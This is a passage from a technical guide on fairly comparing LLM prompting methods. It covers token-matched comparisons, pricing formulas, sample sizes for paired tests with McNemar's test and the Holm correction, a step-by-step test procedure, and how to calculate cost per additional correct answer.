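A method that generates more text or calls the model more often also uses more computation, and a simpler method might do as well with the same amount. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) tested this by using the extra computation to generate more responses with CoT prompting and choosing the most common answer.

With GPT-3.5 and equal numbers of tokens, CoT with voting matched or beat Plan-and-Solve and least-to-most prompting on most of five datasets. The exception was HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and on which Plan-and-Solve with voting did better. The researchers conclude that the gains of these methods come mainly from larger token budgets. The evidence for this is weaker for Plan-and-Solve, which needs only one response. In its original tests, it still beat zero-shot CoT when both methods used voting over ten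 responses, though they may not have used the same number of tokens.

Wang, Jain and colleagues describe three ways to measure the budget: the number of calls, the total tokens and the price. The price of a call is

c = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of input and output tokens and α₁ and α₂ are their prices. They prefer total tokens as a general measure, but the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a few-shot prompt takes 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, while a zero-shot prompt takes 100 and 300. The few-shot prompt uses almost three times as many tokens. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, though, it costs the same as 1,500 input tokens and the zero-shot prompt costs the same as 1,600.

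A fair comparison matches the number of tokens the model uses, not the limit it is allowed. When Verma raised Qwen3-8B's limit on GSM8K from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the average response grew only from 290 to 293 tokens.

Accuracy gains shrink as prompting methods use more tokens. In *Incorporating Token Usage into Prompting Strategy Evaluation*, Sypherd, Petrov and colleagues (2025) calculated how many extra tokens per question were needed for each additional percentage point of accuracy. For three open models on three benchmarks, moving from a plain question to few-shot CoT took about 65 tokens per point, while moving from few-shot CoT to a vote over ten responses took about 6,700. They estimated token counts from character counts and left out reasoning models, so the hundredfold difference is more informative than either number.

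### How many questions a comparison needs

When two methods answer the same questions, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong can show which is better. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 57.5% of 40 planning tasks with a direct prompt and 77.5% with CoT. The model solved nine tasks only with CoT and one only with the direct prompt.

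If the methods were equally good, each of those ten tasks would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1, in either direction, would then be 22/1,024, or about 2% (the exact form of McNemar's test). That would normally count as significant, but the study made many such comparisons, and a few will look significant by luck. After the Holm correction, a standard adjustment for this problem, none of the gains from prompting remained significant. A 20-point gain may well be real, but 40 tasks are too few to establish it.

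It is better to work out the number of questions beforehand. For small gaps, a formula in Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, simplifies to

N ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / g²,

where d is the share of questions on which one method is right and the other wrong, and g is the gap to detect. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, the risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists. If the methods disagree on 20% of questions and the gap is 4 points, N is 7.84 × 0.20 / 0.04², or about 980. Other cases are:

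| Gap to detect | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 | 5,880 |
| 4 points | 490 | 980 | 1,470 |
| 8 points | 123 | 245 | 368 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions. A trial of 50 to 100 questions gives a rough value for d. In the examples from earlier sections, d was about 14% when Llama 3.1 8B solved GSM8K with and without worked examples, and about 16% when Qwen-2.5-7B answered MMLU questions with and without written steps.

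If two methods disagree on 20% of HumanEval's 164 problems, with one solving the problem and the other failing, the benchmark can reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more. Self-planning led CoT prompting by only about 6 points there. At the same disagreement rate, detecting the 0.2-point difference between CoT and Plan-and-Solve in ReasonLab would take roughly 392,000 questions, and few users would care about a gap that small.

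A paired comparison, which tests both methods on the same questions, needs fewer questions than an unpaired one. With separate sets of questions, detecting a difference between accuracies of 60% and 64% would take about 2,300 questions per method. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala calculated that an unpaired comparison would typically need 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparison in general, because it reduces noise without extra work.

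Some calculators can instead lead users to test too few questions. Several report the number of questions for two separate groups, and a user may then multiply that number by one minus the correlation between the methods' results. In Kotawala's example, this gives 515 questions when the right number is 1,028.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark. The formulas assume independent questions, but ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten about separate passages.

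### A test procedure

1. Divide the questions before writing any prompts. Use one part to write the worked examples, build the Auto-CoT set and choose the wording, and keep the other part for the final test. A question whose solution appears in the prompt can't also be a test question. Give each method the same number of attempts at its wording.

2. Run every method on the same model version, with the same settings and software, and record them. Include the normal prompt with no added instruction as well as direct answering.

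3. Raise the token limit until almost no response hits it, checking the longest method first. If the real application needs a tight limit, test with that limit and report how many responses each method failed to finish.

4. Fix the rule for finding the answer, then check it by hand on about 50 responses from each method. Look for answers that the program can't read, intermediate results that it mistakes for answers, and worked examples that the model has written itself.

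5. Measure the tokens that each method uses, including hidden ones. If one uses several times as many as another, add a version of the cheaper method that spends the same amount on voting. Voting needs answers that a program can match, so for code, generate several programs and select one with the sample tests.

6. Repeat each run, at least three times if the budget allows. Average the results for each question before comparing the methods. Three answers to 300 questions are still evidence about 300 questions, not 900.

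7. Count the questions that only one method got right, and apply McNemar's test. It needs one result per question, so with repeated runs, resample the questions many times and see how much the average gap varies. Report the range as well as the gap. For a 4-point gap on 980 questions with 20% disagreement, the 95% range is about 1 to 7 points. When comparing several methods, use the Holm correction: with 20 comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025.

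8. Confirm the winner on new questions if the trial was small. In one of Zhang and Zhang's tests, a concise CoT prompt beat ordinary CoT by 27 to 24 on 30 trial questions, then lost by 322 to 339 on the other 470.

9. Report the cost per correct answer, which is the total cost divided by the number of right answers. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses a measure of this kind, in dollars. Include the calls that produced wrong answers and the cost of building any worked examples.

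The cost of each *additional* correct answer is often more useful for a decision. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions:

| Method | Total cost | Right answers | Cost per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | $2.00 | 600 | 0.33 cents |
| CoT prompting | $5.00 | 640 | 0.78 cents |

CoT prompting costs $3 more and gets 40 more questions right, so each additional right answer costs 7.5 cents. If a person has to correct every mistake at 10 cents each, CoT prompting saves $4 in corrections, which is more than the extra $3. If each correction costs only 5 cents, it saves $2, and direct answering is the better choice.
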